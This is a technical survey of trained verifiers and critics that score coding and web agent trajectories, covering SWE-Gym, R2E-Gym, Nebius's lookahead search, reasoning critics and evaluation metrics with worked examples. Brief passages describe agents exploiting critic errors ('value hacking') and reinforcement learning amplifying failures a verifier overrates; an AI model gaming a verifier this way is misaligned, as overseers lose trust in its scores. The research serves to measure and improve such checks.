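# Trained verifiers and reward models for coding and web agent trajectories

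## Agent trajectories, verifiers and how verifiers are measured

A software agent is a language model that works on a programming task by issuing commands, reading the output and choosing the next command. A web agent does the same in a browser. Both often fail, and a failed attempt can look much like a successful one, ending with a tidy code change or a plausible answer. A verifier is any procedure that scores an attempt for correctness. Many verifiers are language models that read the record of an attempt and estimate the chance that it succeeded.

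A *trajectory* is the record of an agent's messages, its actions and everything the environment returned. The *policy* is the language model that drives the agent. The *scaffold* is the software around the model that gives it tools, prompts and a loop to act in.

### Two short trajectories

Suppose an issue on GitHub, a site where many open-source projects keep their code, reports that a function called `parse_date` crashes on blank input and should return nothing instead. A short (invented) trajectory could run like this:

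1. The agent receives the issue and a copy of the repository, and searches the files for `parse_date`. The search returns one file and a line number.
2. The agent opens the file. The function hands its input straight to a converter, which crashes if the text holds no date.
3. The agent adds a line that returns nothing when the text is empty.
4. The agent runs the project's existing tests, and all 42 pass.
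5. The agent submits the code change, known as a *patch*.

The patch is wrong because an input of three spaces is also blank and still crashes the function. A test for that case would expose the error. Without one, a verifier has to notice the mismatch between "blank" in the issue and "empty" in the code, even though every visible signal in the trajectory is good.

Real trajectories are longer. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected successful trajectories from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet that averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens (word fragments). On harder tasks in late 2026, *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Pigott, 2026) measured median lengths between 33 and 166 steps, depending on the model.

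In one task from the web benchmark WebArena, the agent must name the customer with the most cancellations in an online store's history. It might open the store's administration page, go to the list of orders, filter it for cancelled ones, count the names and answer "Samantha Jones", the reference answer. *AGENTREWARDBENCH* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) represents such a trajectory as a sequence o₁, (r₁, a₁), o₂, (r₂, a₂), …, oₙ, where each o is an observation of the browser, each a is an action, and each r is the reasoning the agent gave for that action. An observation contains a screenshot and two text versions of the page, so even a few clicks produce a lot of material, and whoever builds a verifier has to decide how much of it to give the verifier.

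### How the benchmarks decide success

To train or test a verifier, researchers need to know which trajectories succeeded. For code, they usually get this from *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023). Its 2,294 tasks come from accepted code contributions to 12 popular Python repositories. Each contribution resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests, and at least one of those tests failed before the fix and passed after it. An agent gets the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. The benchmark then applies the agent's patch and runs *hidden tests*, which the agent has not seen. At least one checks the reported problem, and a median of 51 more per task check that old behaviour still works. The patch counts as correct only if all of them pass.

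Some of the original SWE-bench tasks had vague issues or misleading tests, so in August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a subset of 500 tasks that professional developers had vetted. *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving* (2025) reports that each task received three annotations. The tests still contain errors.

The best agents now solve nearly all the tasks in this benchmark. On September 1, 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard had Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%, all in a minimal scaffold whose only tool is a command line. Vals AI no longer runs new models on the benchmark. OpenAI had already stopped using it in February because of flawed tests and the leakage of tasks into training data (*Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, 2026).

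Even a perfect verifier can add at most three percentage points to a policy that already solves 97% of tasks, so a large verifier gain on SWE-bench Verified can only occur with a much weaker policy. Models still fail often on harder tasks. Pigott gave seven frontier models 100 expert-written tasks in unfamiliar codebases, with partial credit. Claude Opus 5.5 scored highest, at 67.3%, and on 80 of the tasks no model earned full credit in all five of its runs.

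WebArena plays the same role for web agents. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *WebArena*, built working copies of a shop, a forum, a code-hosting site and a store administration system, and wrote 812 tasks with a success rule for each. Where the task asks for information, the rule compares the agent's answer with a reference answer in one of three ways:

- `exact_match` requires the two to be identical.
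- `must_include` requires the answer to contain the reference.
- `fuzzy_match` asks a language model (GPT-4, at the time) whether the two mean the same.

When a task asks the agent to change something on a site or reach a particular page, a small program inspects the site itself. For example, if the task is to post a question about needing a car in New York, the program finds the latest post and checks that its address contains the New York forum and its text contains "a car in NYC". Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and the agent should answer that they cannot be done.

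The customer question is scored with `exact_match`, so an agent that gives the right name inside a full sentence could score zero. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) lists exact matching and output formatting among the factors that can change a recorded score even when the agent achieves the same result.

In 2023 the best GPT-4 agent completed 14.41% of WebArena's tasks, while human participants completed 78.24% of a sample. The top result on the original benchmark is now 74.3%, according to Steel's public leaderboard. *WebArena Verified* repaired the rules after an audit of all 812 tasks, and *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) reports an agent that completed 600 of them, or 73.9%, on that version. On a newer and broader benchmark, *WebArena-Pro* (2026), the best two agents (GPT 6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, each in its developer's own coding scaffold) tie at 62.3%. So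 a verifier still has considerable room to improve web agents' results, more than it has with coding agents on SWE-bench Verified.

### Kinds of verifier

A *trained verifier* is a model fine-tuned on labelled trajectories to judge new ones. Papers also call trained verifiers "critics" or "reward models". A *prompted judge* is a general model that is given a trajectory and instructed to assess it, without being trained for the task. A trained verifier needs thousands of labelled trajectories and may learn patterns specific to the agent that produced them. A prompted judge needs no labels, but it has not been tuned to the ways agents fail.

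Trained verifiers go back to *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), in which Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues labelled a model's solutions to school mathematics problems by whether the final answers were correct, then trained a verifier on those labels. Using the verifier to pick the best of 100 new solutions helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. Picking from more candidates helped up to about 400 and then began to hurt, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

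Verifiers also differ in whether they run code. An *execution-based* verifier does, for example by running tests that a model has written for the issue, while an *execution-free* verifier only reads the code. In the `parse_date` example, an execution-based verifier would catch the bug if one of its tests used a string of spaces as input. An execution-free verifier would have to find the bug by reasoning about the code, but it wouldn't need a working installation of the project, which is hard to set up for many repositories.

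An *outcome reward* is one score for the whole trajectory, and a *process reward* is a score for each step. Hidden tests supply outcome labels directly, since the final patch either passes or fails them. They do not show which steps went wrong, so process labels have to come from people, stronger models or inference from the outcome. Usage of these terms varies somewhat. *SWE-CRITIX* (Hu and Chong, 2026) sorts verifiers by whether they evaluate only the end product or also the path to it, and classifies its own verifier as "process" although that verifier gives a single verdict on each trajectory.

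### What the scores are for

Most coding papers measure how well a verifier *picks among attempts*. The agent tries the same task several times, the verifier scores each trajectory, and the system submits the attempt with the highest score. The result depends only on which attempt ranks first.

*Stopping early* saves money. An agent can make attempts in sequence and stop when one scores above a threshold, or abandon a run whose score falls too low. The threshold is useful only if scores reflect the actual chance of success. If attempts that score 0.9 succeed only half the time, the agent will stop searching too soon.

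The other two uses feed back into training. In *filtering training data*, developers fine-tune a policy on only the trajectories that the verifier accepts. Lù and colleagues chose precision as their main measure with this use in mind, since the policy is trained to imitate every failure that the verifier wrongly accepts. In *rewarding reinforcement learning*, the policy generates trajectories, the verifier scores them and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This use is probably the most demanding of the four because the policy keeps changing in response to the verifier, so if some kind of failure earns high scores, training will produce more of it.

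### Measuring verdicts

A verifier that outputs scores can give verdicts by accepting every trajectory that scores above a threshold. *Precision* is then the share of accepted trajectories that succeeded, and *recall* is the share of successful trajectories that the verifier accepts. The *false positive rate* is the share of failed trajectories that it accepts.

The counts that Hu and Chong published show why one of these figures is never enough. Their test set has 43,445 coding trajectories, of which 28,741 passed the tests and 14,704 failed. A general 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, accepted 24,536 of the successes and 12,555 of the failures. Its recall and false positive rate are both 85%, meaning it accepted good and bad trajectories equally often. Its precision of 66% is just the success rate of the whole test set. Without the false positive rate, the model could look like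 a mediocre but usable judge. After training, the same model accepted 24,499 successes and 5,278 failures. Recall stayed at 85%, precision rose to 82% and the false positive rate fell to 36%.

*AUC* (the area under the curve that plots recall against false positive rate) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It equals the chance that a randomly drawn successful trajectory scores higher than a randomly drawn failed one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1.

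*Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how well the scores work as probabilities. Trajectories are grouped into bins by score, and ECE is the average absolute difference between a bin's mean score and its actual success rate, weighted by the number of trajectories in the bin. Halving every score would not change the AUC or which attempt the verifier picks, but it could ruin the calibration. A verifier can therefore be good for selecting among attempts and bad for deciding when to stop.

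### Measuring selection

*pass@1* is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts does, which is also the success rate of a perfect selector. The standard estimator comes from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). Make n attempts at a task, with n at least as large as k, and let c be the number that succeed. Then

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

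averaged over tasks, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all k-sized groups that consist entirely of failures. With ten attempts, three successes and k = 2, it is 21/45, so pass@2 is 53%. The obvious shortcut is to plug the observed success rate into 1 − (1 − 0.3)², which gives 51%. On average the shortcut comes out too low.

*best@k* (some papers write RM@k) is the success rate when the verifier picks one of k attempts. A verifier that picks at random gets pass@1, and a perfect one gets pass@k. The *share of the gap captured* places a real verifier between the two:

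(best@k − pass@1) / (pass@k − pass@1).

It can go below zero, if the verifier picks worse than chance.

Here is a small invented case, with three tasks, four attempts at each and a verifier's score for every attempt.

| Task | Attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.91, success | 0.35, failure | 0.84, success | 0.20, failure |
| B | 0.80, success | 0.97, failure | 0.71, success | 0.76, success |
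| C | 0.31, failure | 0.12, failure | 0.66, success | 0.40, failure |

Six of the twelve attempts succeed, so pass@1 is 50%. Every task has at least one success, so pass@4 is 100%. The verifier picks attempt 1 for task A, attempt 2 for task B and attempt 3 for task C. Two of those picks are right, so best@4 is 67%. The verifier therefore captures (67 − 50) / (100 − 50), or one third, of the gap between pass@1 and pass@4.

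This verifier looks strong by the other measures. At a threshold of 0.5, it accepts all six successes and one of the six failures, for a recall of 100%, a precision of 86% and a false positive rate of 17%. The success scores higher in 30 of the 36 possible pairs of a success and a failure, so the AUC is 0.83. The calibration error is 0.14 with two bins split at 0.5. But the failure it accepts has the highest score in task B, so choosing the top-scoring trajectory fails that task, while a random pick would have solved it three times in four.

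The verifier's score on task B falls as the number of attempts rises. If it chooses between two of the four attempts, drawn at random, the failed attempt is among them half the time and the verifier picks it, so best@2 for the task is 50%. With three attempts the score is 25%, and with all four it is zero. A perfect selector would solve the task every time with two or more attempts, because only one of the four is a failure.

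Suppose a second verifier scores the same twelve attempts. It gives one success in each task a score of at least 0.80. The other three successes get 0.35, 0.30 and 0.25, while the six failures get 0.55, 0.50, 0.45, 0.40, 0.20 and 0.10. Its AUC is only 0.67, but it still picks a successful attempt on all three tasks and captures the entire gap.

AUC can also mislead when it pools attempts from different tasks, as it does here. A verifier that can identify easy tasks and gives every attempt at them a high score will get a good pooled AUC, because most attempts at easy tasks succeed. It may still be unable to pick out the correct attempt from four at the same task, which is all that selection requires.

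## SWE-Gym and the first critics trained on coding agent trajectories

The first verifiers trained on coding agents' trajectories picked the best of several attempts. Nebius, a cloud-computing company, described one in a 2024 blog post, and Pan and colleagues released SWE-Gym that December. Both groups used open models that solved only about a fifth of SWE-bench Verified in a single attempt. Their scores are far below those of today's agents, but later verifiers still use most of their method.

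### SWE-Gym's verifier

SWE-Gym is a set of 2,438 programming tasks from 11 Python repositories, none of which appear in SWE-bench. Each task comes with an issue, tests and a working installation of the project. The installations were the expensive part: Pan and colleagues put about 200 hours of their own labour into them. With the installations in place, labels are cheap, because an agent can attempt a task any number of times and the tests decide each attempt. The pipeline has five steps:

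1. *Sample trajectories.* GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted the tasks in OpenHands, an open-source scaffold with a command line and a file editor. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Coder-32B on 491 of their successes raised that model from 7.0% to 20.6% on SWE-bench Verified. The fine-tuned model then became the policy and made its own attempts at the SWE-Gym tasks.
2. *Label them.* A trajectory counts as a success if its patch passes the task's tests.
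3. *Balance them.* After dropping trajectories of more than 32,000 tokens, the researchers had 443 successes from GPT-4o and Claude and 875 from the policy. They drew an equal number of failures at random from each source, for 1,318 successes and 1,318 failures.
4. *Fine-tune a judge.* A second copy of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reads the whole trajectory under a prompt that asks whether the assistant resolved the request. It learns to answer YES for successes and NO for failures.
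5. *Score new trajectories.* The verifier's answer is less useful than its confidence, so the score comes from the probabilities that the model assigns to the two possible answers:

score = P(YES) / (P(YES) + P(NO)).

If the model gives YES a probability of 0.54 and NO 0.36, with the remaining 0.10 spread over other words, the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. This score can rank two trajectories that would both get a YES.

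Balancing was necessary because most attempts failed. Of the 6,048 trajectories sampled from GPT-4o and Claude, 5,557 were failures, so a model trained on them could be right 92% of the time by always answering NO. But balancing also makes the scores less accurate as probabilities. Suppose the verifier learned its balanced data perfectly and gives a trajectory 0.80, or odds of four to one. If only one attempt in five succeeds in practice, the prior odds are one to four instead of even, and the real chance of success is 50%. This wouldn't change the ranking of attempts at a single task, but it would make a rule that stops at a given score unreliable.

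The researchers then let the policy make up to 16 attempts at every task in SWE-bench Verified. These are their results from December 2024, with the share of the gap worked out from them:

| Attempts | pass@k | best@k | Share of the gap captured |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20.6% | 20.6% | |
| 8 | 37.8% | 29.8% | 53% |
| 16 | 42.8% | 32.0% | 51% |

With 16 attempts, the verifier raised the success rate by 11.4 points over the first attempt's 20.6%, which is 57 more tasks out of 500. A perfect selector would have raised it by 22.2 points. These comparisons are approximate because the policy made its first attempt at temperature 0 (always choosing the likeliest next word) and the others at 0.5, so 20.6% is not quite the average over all 16. Doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 added 2.2 points.

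The verifier's performance depended heavily on its training data. In an ablation with eight attempts, a verifier trained on the full mixture reached about 27%. One trained only on GPT-4o and Claude trajectories levelled off around 22%, barely better than making one attempt, and one trained only on the policy's own trajectories fell in between. This suggests that a verifier needs training on the mistakes of the policy it will evaluate. Dataset size may explain part of the difference, since GPT-4o and Claude supplied only a third of the successes.

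Many of the failures from those two models were also too easy to recognise. At least a quarter of them had nine messages or fewer, while the shortest success had 13. A verifier can learn to reject such trajectories by their length, but that doesn't help it choose between two long, plausible attempts.

The ablation updated all of the model's weights. For the main result, Pan and colleagues used LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. With eight attempts, LoRA reached 29.8%, against 27.2% for full fine-tuning on the same data. Pan and colleagues suggest that LoRA limits overfitting, which is plausible with only 2,636 examples. Later projects used much larger training sets and let the verifier read longer trajectories.

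The method also worked with Moatless Tools, a scaffold that leads the model through fixed stages. The verifier for this scaffold read the issue, the relevant code and the patch, but no transcript. On SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of the original benchmark, using the verifier to pick from eight attempts raised a 32-billion-parameter policy's score from 19.7% to 26.3%. With a 7-billion-parameter policy and a verifier of the same size, the score rose from 10% to 13.3% and stopped improving after four attempts.

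### Giving every step a value

SWE-Gym's verifier gives one score to a finished trajectory. A critic that steers an agent while it works has to score each action, and the hidden tests don't provide labels for individual actions. Reinforcement learning has a standard way to get these labels.

The *value* of an action, Q, is the final reward the policy can expect if it takes that action and then carries on as usual. When success earns 1 and failure 0, this is the policy's chance of success after taking the action. The simplest way to estimate it, called a Monte Carlo estimate, is to label every action with the trajectory's outcome. These labels are noisy. For example, a search that finds the right file is labeled 0 if the agent then botches the edit.

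*Temporal-difference learning* instead compares each estimate with the one that follows it. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the update as

Q(sₜ, aₜ) ← Q(sₜ, aₜ) + η [rₜ + γ Q(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) − Q(sₜ, aₜ)].

Here sₜ is everything the agent has seen up to step t, and aₜ is the action it takes. The reward rₜ is zero until the last action, when it equals the test result. The learning rate η sets how far the estimate moves, and the discount γ, at most 1, makes later rewards count for less. The expression in brackets is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the current estimate and the target, which is a better-informed estimate. After the last action there is no next value, so the target is the test result.

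This rule passes the outcome back only one action at a time. A version called TD(λ) mixes it with the Monte Carlo label. It computes the targets G from the last action backwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γ [(1 − λ) Qₜ₊₁ + λ Gₜ₊₁].

At λ = 0 this is the one-step rule, and at λ = 1 it uses only the outcome and none of the critic's own estimates.

Take a shortened form of the `parse_date` trajectory with four actions, where the agent searches for the function, edits it, runs the existing tests and submits. Suppose the critic currently values these at 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70, growing more confident as the run goes smoothly. The patch then fails the hidden tests. With γ = 1, the targets are:

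| Action | Current value | Target, λ = 0 | Target, λ = 0.7 | Target, λ = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Edit | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Run tests | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0 |
| Submit | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.7, for example, the target for running the tests is 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.21. With a learning rate of 0.1, the value of running the tests moves from 0.60 to 0.60 + 0.1 × (0.21 − 0.60) = 0.56. The value of the search, which was a sensible action, barely falls. At λ = 1, the search would have a target of 0, the same as the submission. At λ = 0, the failure changes only the submission's value on this pass, and it would take three more passes to affect the search's value. If the patch had succeeded, the four targets at λ = 0.7 would have been 0.72, 0.82, 0.91 and 1.

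The critic has to see many trajectories in which similar edits led to failure to learn that this one went wrong at the edit, because the arithmetic does not show it.

### The OpenHands critic of April 2025

*SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) describes a similar critic that All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, trained on SWE-Gym trajectories. The critic again uses Qwen2.5-Coder-32B as its base, with an added layer that outputs a number instead of a word. The last action gets a label of 1 if the patch passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't, and each earlier action gets 0.99 times the label of the next one.

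The labels in a successful four-action trajectory are therefore 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1, and the first action in a successful 50-action trajectory is labeled 0.61. Every action in a failed trajectory is labeled 0, even if the action itself was good. Wang calls this temporal-difference learning, but the labels don't depend on the critic's own estimates, so in the terms above it is the λ = 1 case with a discount.

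With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the policy, the system solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt per task and 66.4% when selecting from five attempts, which put it at the top of the public leaderboard in April 2025. The 5.8-point gain cannot be attributed entirely to the critic, because the selection was partly execution-based. Before the critic chose a patch, All Hands AI discarded those that failed either the project's existing tests or tests meant to reproduce the reported bug.

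Wang writes, without giving figures, that the trained critic worked better than prompting an existing model to rank the attempts. Wang also argues that a trained critic should generalise beyond SWE-bench with enough data. OpenHands (2026) later trained a successor on a different kind of label, based on whether code survived in use.

### Search during a run and after it

*Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues at Nebius, 2025) compares two uses of the same critic, which estimates the value of each step. *One-step lookahead* uses the critic during a run. The policy proposes several next actions, the critic scores each, and the agent carries out only the highest-scoring one. In *trajectory selection*, the agent makes several complete attempts and submits the one whose final action has the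 highest value.

A chess program can go much further, exploring one line of play and then returning to the same position to try another. Coding agents usually work inside Docker containers, isolated environments that hold the project and its software, and saving and restoring a container mid-run is unreliable when background processes are active. Replaying the earlier commands in a fresh container is slow and may not lead to the same state. Lookahead avoids the problem because the critic scores actions before the agent executes any of them.

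The Nebius researchers collected 80,000 trajectories on 6,500 issues from 2,500 repositories, alternating between generating attempts and fine-tuning the policy on the successful ones. The critic, built on Llama 3.1 70B, learned to predict TD(λ) targets at the end of every agent turn. Because the data came from successive versions of the policy, the critic's prompt included a label for the version that produced each trajectory.

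Most of the experiments used 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These are the success rates from May 2025, with four candidate actions per step for lookahead:

| Method | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-72B | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One trajectory | 22.8% | 22.0% |
| Lookahead | 32.4% | 29.2% |
| Selection from 5 | 32.3% | 34.0% |
| Selection from 10 | 37.6% | |
| Lookahead and selection from 5 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
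| Lookahead and selection from 10 | 44.1% | |

In all of these figures, an agent that ran out of context or crashed before submitting started again, up to ten more times. These retries alone raised the Qwen policy's score from 16.2% to 22.8%.

For the Qwen policy, lookahead in one trajectory did as well as selecting from five. It also takes much less compute, since most of the compute in a long run goes to processing the history, and proposing four actions instead of one adds only a little output. The two methods combine well, but their benefits overlap, and the advantage of lookahead shrank as the number of attempts grew.

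Using the Nebius critic to select from five attempts closed about half of the gap to pass@5, which was 41.8% for Qwen and 46.0% for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o result is surprising because the critic was not trained on any GPT-4o trajectories, and in the SWE-Gym ablation, training without the policy's own trajectories removed nearly all of the benefit. The Nebius critic had about 30 times as much training data, which may be why it transferred better. But with 50 tasks, each one changes the score by two percentage points, and the GPT-4o selection figures have no error estimate.

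The Qwen policy solved 40.8% of all 500 tasks using both methods, with eight candidates per step and 15 attempts. The 2024 version of the system had scored 48% on the 50 tasks but 40.6% on the full set. Nebius' *Leveraging training and search for better software engineering agents* attributes the drop to fixes the team had made to its own copy of the test environments and to settings it had tuned slightly too closely to the 50 tasks.

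Zainullina and colleagues got their best lookahead results from temporal-difference training with λ = 0.7, which did better than either extreme. In 2024, with 21,000 trajectories, the team had found that temporal-difference training had no advantage over using plain discounted outcomes. A critic that learns partly from its own estimates needs enough training for those estimates to settle, so the method may help only on larger datasets.

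With a lower discount factor γ, the agents took fewer steps and solved fewer tasks. They tended to skip reproducing the bug or testing the fix, presumably because a heavy discount favours finishing quickly.

Lookahead worked better with larger critics. Without a critic or the restarts, the Qwen policy solved 16.2% of the 50 tasks. Lookahead with critics of 7 and 8 billion parameters raised that to 20.2% and 21.0%, and the 70-billion-parameter critic raised it to 26.8%. In the 2024 experiments, Nebius also prompted GPT-4o, which had not been trained as a critic, to choose among the candidate actions, but the agent did no better than without lookahead.

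Two later projects developed the idea of intervening during a run. In *AgentPRM*, Xi, Liao and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to predict both the value of each action and the change in value from the previous action. They tested it in a simulated shop and two game-like environments, where a search can keep several partial trajectories open at once. They found that a model trained only on outcomes can guide such a search poorly. In the shop, with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, widening the search from 2 × 2 to 8 × 8 candidates cut the outcome model's score from 19.5 to 8.0, while AgentPRM's rose from 30.5 to 62.5.

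*Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) trained small critics to write feedback for a coding agent instead of scoring its options. The critics raised the success rates of six agents on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points. The training tasks differed from the benchmark's but came from the same repositories, so the critics may have become somewhat familiar with the code.

### Rising scores on failed trajectories

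The critic that Zainullina and colleagues trained gave successful trajectories higher values on average than failed ones, and the difference widened as a run went on. There was already a small difference before the agent's first action, apparently because the critic could estimate the task's difficulty from the issue. That estimate doesn't help choose between runs on the same issue.

Lookahead raised the critic's value estimates for failed trajectories, which the researchers call *value hacking*. Suppose four candidate actions each have a true value of 0.30, and the critic estimates them at 0.20, 0.28, 0.33 and 0.39. Lookahead picks the last one and records a gain, although the agent is no better off. Repeated at every step, this leads the agent towards actions the critic overrates. The researchers propose retraining the critic on the misleading trajectories that the search finds, probably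 several times, which takes a lot of compute.

Selection among finished attempts can have a similar problem. In the 2024 experiments, making more attempts did not always improve the result, because the critic occasionally gave an odd trajectory a high score. Cobbe and colleagues had seen the same effect on mathematics problems, but only after hundreds of solutions. The 2025 critic did not show this decline within the range tested.

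### Critics that reason before scoring

The critics described so far read a trajectory once and immediately output a score. In 2025, Yangel and Polezhaev, in Nebius' *Reasoning critics enable better parallel search for software engineering agents*, tried having the critic reason before scoring. They started with a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek and prompted it to examine the trajectory, then answer GOOD or BAD. The model could perform the task, but it accepted too many of the failures along with most of the successes.

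They then trained it by reinforcement learning, which needs no written examples of good reasoning, only the test result to check each verdict against. On the first try the model learned to answer BAD every time, whatever its reasoning said, because most of the training trajectories were failures. Balancing the data fixed that. The researchers also tried rewards that punish a wrongly accepted failure more than a wrongly rejected success:

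| Verdict | Balanced | Precision | More precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Success accepted | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Success rejected | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Failure accepted | 0 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Failure rejected | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each scheme sets a threshold probability above which GOOD has a higher expected reward than BAD. If the critic assigns probability p to a patch being correct, then under the strictest scheme the expected reward is 0.5p − (1 − p) for GOOD and 1 − p for BAD, so the threshold is 0.80. It is 0.65 for the middle scheme and 0.50 for the balanced one.

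A single GOOD or BAD verdict cannot rank ten attempts, so the critic judged each trajectory ten times and scored it by the share of GOOD verdicts. Selection improved with more judgments per trajectory, up to about 20.

One of the two stricter critics was the best at choosing among ten attempts on the 50 tasks, and the balanced one was the worst of the reasoning critics. The prompted model did about as well as the other strict critic. It accepted some correct patches that the strict critic rejected, but also some incorrect ones. With many attempts to rank, both beat the earlier critic that output a value directly. So even in 2025, a prompted judge could match or beat some trained critics, provided that it reasoned and voted.

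That advantage did not appear in every test. Yangel and Polezhaev also tested the critics on trajectories from a different scaffold, produced by policies that were not in the training data. The stricter trained critics did best with both a weaker and a stronger policy, though only by a small margin with the stronger one, where the prompted model was no better than a random choice.

Even the best reasoning critic fell short of a perfect selector. Its confident mistakes suggest that a trajectory can lack the information needed to spot an error. In one task from Django, a web framework, the agent had to make a function argument optional. It changed the function, and its own test passed, but the hidden tests called a wrapper in another file that needed the same change. The agent had never searched for that file, so the trajectory didn't mention it. A critic that reads only the trajectory could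 have caught the error only by rejecting the patch because the agent hadn't looked further, and that rule would also have rejected a great many of this agent's correct patches.

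## R2E-Gym: combining a trained verifier with generated tests

A test that called the wrapper would have exposed the error in the Django patch. *R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, April 2025) trained one model to read trajectories and another to write tests, then combined their scores. Each verifier alone raised a 32-billion-parameter agent's success rate on SWE-bench Verified from 34.4% to about 43%, and the two together raised it to 51.0%.

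### The two verifiers

R2E-Gym is a set of 8,135 programming tasks, more than three times as many as SWE-Gym. The researchers reached this size by building tasks from commits (recorded code changes) instead of reported issues. A language model wrote an issue for each commit, based on the code change and on tests that failed before the change. If a commit had no tests, a model that could see the correct fix wrote them too, so some of R2E-Gym's success labels depend on generated tests. For training, the researchers used 4,578 tasks from 10 repositories that do not appear in SWE-bench.

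The policy is Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, fine-tuned on 3,321 successful trajectories from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The execution-free verifier, called the *reading model* below, closely follows SWE-Gym's recipe. It is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder model, fine-tuned with LoRA on 5,700 trajectories from Claude and the policy, half of them successful. It reads the issue, the trajectory and the patch, and its score, s_read, is computed from the probabilities it assigns to YES and NO, as in SWE-Gym.

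The execution-based verifier has two parts. One is a *testing agent*, another fine-tuned copy of the 32-billion-parameter model, which explores the repository, looks at the existing tests and writes a script with ten new tests for the issue. The researchers trained it on 2,203 trajectories in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same job, and did little to filter out those that produced bad tests.

The other part is a *regression filter*, which runs the project's existing tests to check that a patch has not broken anything. If T is the number of generated tests that a patch passes and R is the number of existing tests that it passes, then

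s_test = T if no other candidate has a higher R, and 0 otherwise.

A patch that breaks even one existing test scores zero if another candidate passes all of them, no matter how many generated tests the patch passes. If every candidate breaks the same test, that failure doesn't lower any candidate's score.

### The combined score

The combined score keeps only the n candidates that the reading model ranks highest, and adds the two scores for those:

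s = s_read + s_test for the top n, and −∞ for the rest.

The regression filter comes after this shortlist. Otherwise, a discarded patch could have the highest R, and every remaining patch would get a test score of zero.

Three invented patches for the `parse_date` issue, in which blank input should return nothing, all pass the existing tests. One of the ten generated tests has a typo and crashes on any patch, so a patch can pass at most nine.

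| Patch | Reading model | Generated tests passed | Combined score, n = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: returns nothing for empty text | 0.85 | 6 | 6.85 |
| B: returns nothing for empty text or spaces | 0.70 | 9 | 9.70 |
| C: returns nothing whenever the converter crashes | 0.20 | 9 | excluded |

Only B is correct. A still crashes when the input is three spaces, and C accepts "banana" when it should raise an error. The trained verifier alone would rank A first. The generated tests alone can't distinguish B from C, because none of them uses "banana" as an input. The combined score ranks B first.

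In this case B would also have won without the shortlist, by 9.70 to 9.20. Now suppose that the tenth test runs properly but wrongly expects "n/a" to return nothing. C passes that test and B does not, so C would win by 10.20 to 9.70 if the shortlist had not removed C.

The reading model's score, s_read, is never more than 1, so it cannot make up for a lead of even one test. The reading model picks the finalists, the number of tests passed ranks them, and s_read breaks ties.

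### What each part adds

Jain and colleagues made 26 attempts at each task in SWE-bench Verified and selected among them in several ways. These are the results from April 2025, with the share of the gap worked out from them:

| Selection method | Success rate | Share of the gap captured |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One attempt (pass@1) | 34.4% | |
| Reading model alone | 42.8% | 28% |
| Generated tests and regression filter | 43.7% | 31% |
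| Reading model and existing tests | 47.4% | 43% |
| Combined score, without the shortlist | 49.8% | 51% |
| Combined score | 51.0% | 55% |
| Perfect selector (pass@26) | 64.4% | 100% |

More than half of the combined score's advantage over the reading model comes from the project's existing tests. These are probably unusually useful on this benchmark because, like most of the hidden tests, they check that old behaviour still works. The generated tests add 3.6 points, or 18 tasks out of 500. The shortlist adds six tasks, which could be chance.

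Exploring the repository seems to help the testing agent. When R2E-Gym replaced the agent's tests with those from Agentless, an earlier system that writes tests without interacting with the repository, the combined score fell to 48.8%.

Extra tests can also help more than extra attempts. Going from 16 attempts to 21 raised the success rate from 47.6% to 48.4%, while keeping 16 attempts and running the testing agent five more times raised it to 49.3%. A run of the testing agent also usually takes much less compute than an attempt at the task.

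### Why generated tests stall

Choosing the patch that passes the most tests fails when a wrong patch passes as many as the best correct one. To measure how often tests prevent this, Jain and colleagues call a test *distinguishing* if the best wrong patch and the best correct patch get different results on it. This normally means that at least one correct patch passes the test and every wrong patch fails it. For most problems, fewer than 20% of the generated tests were distinguishing.

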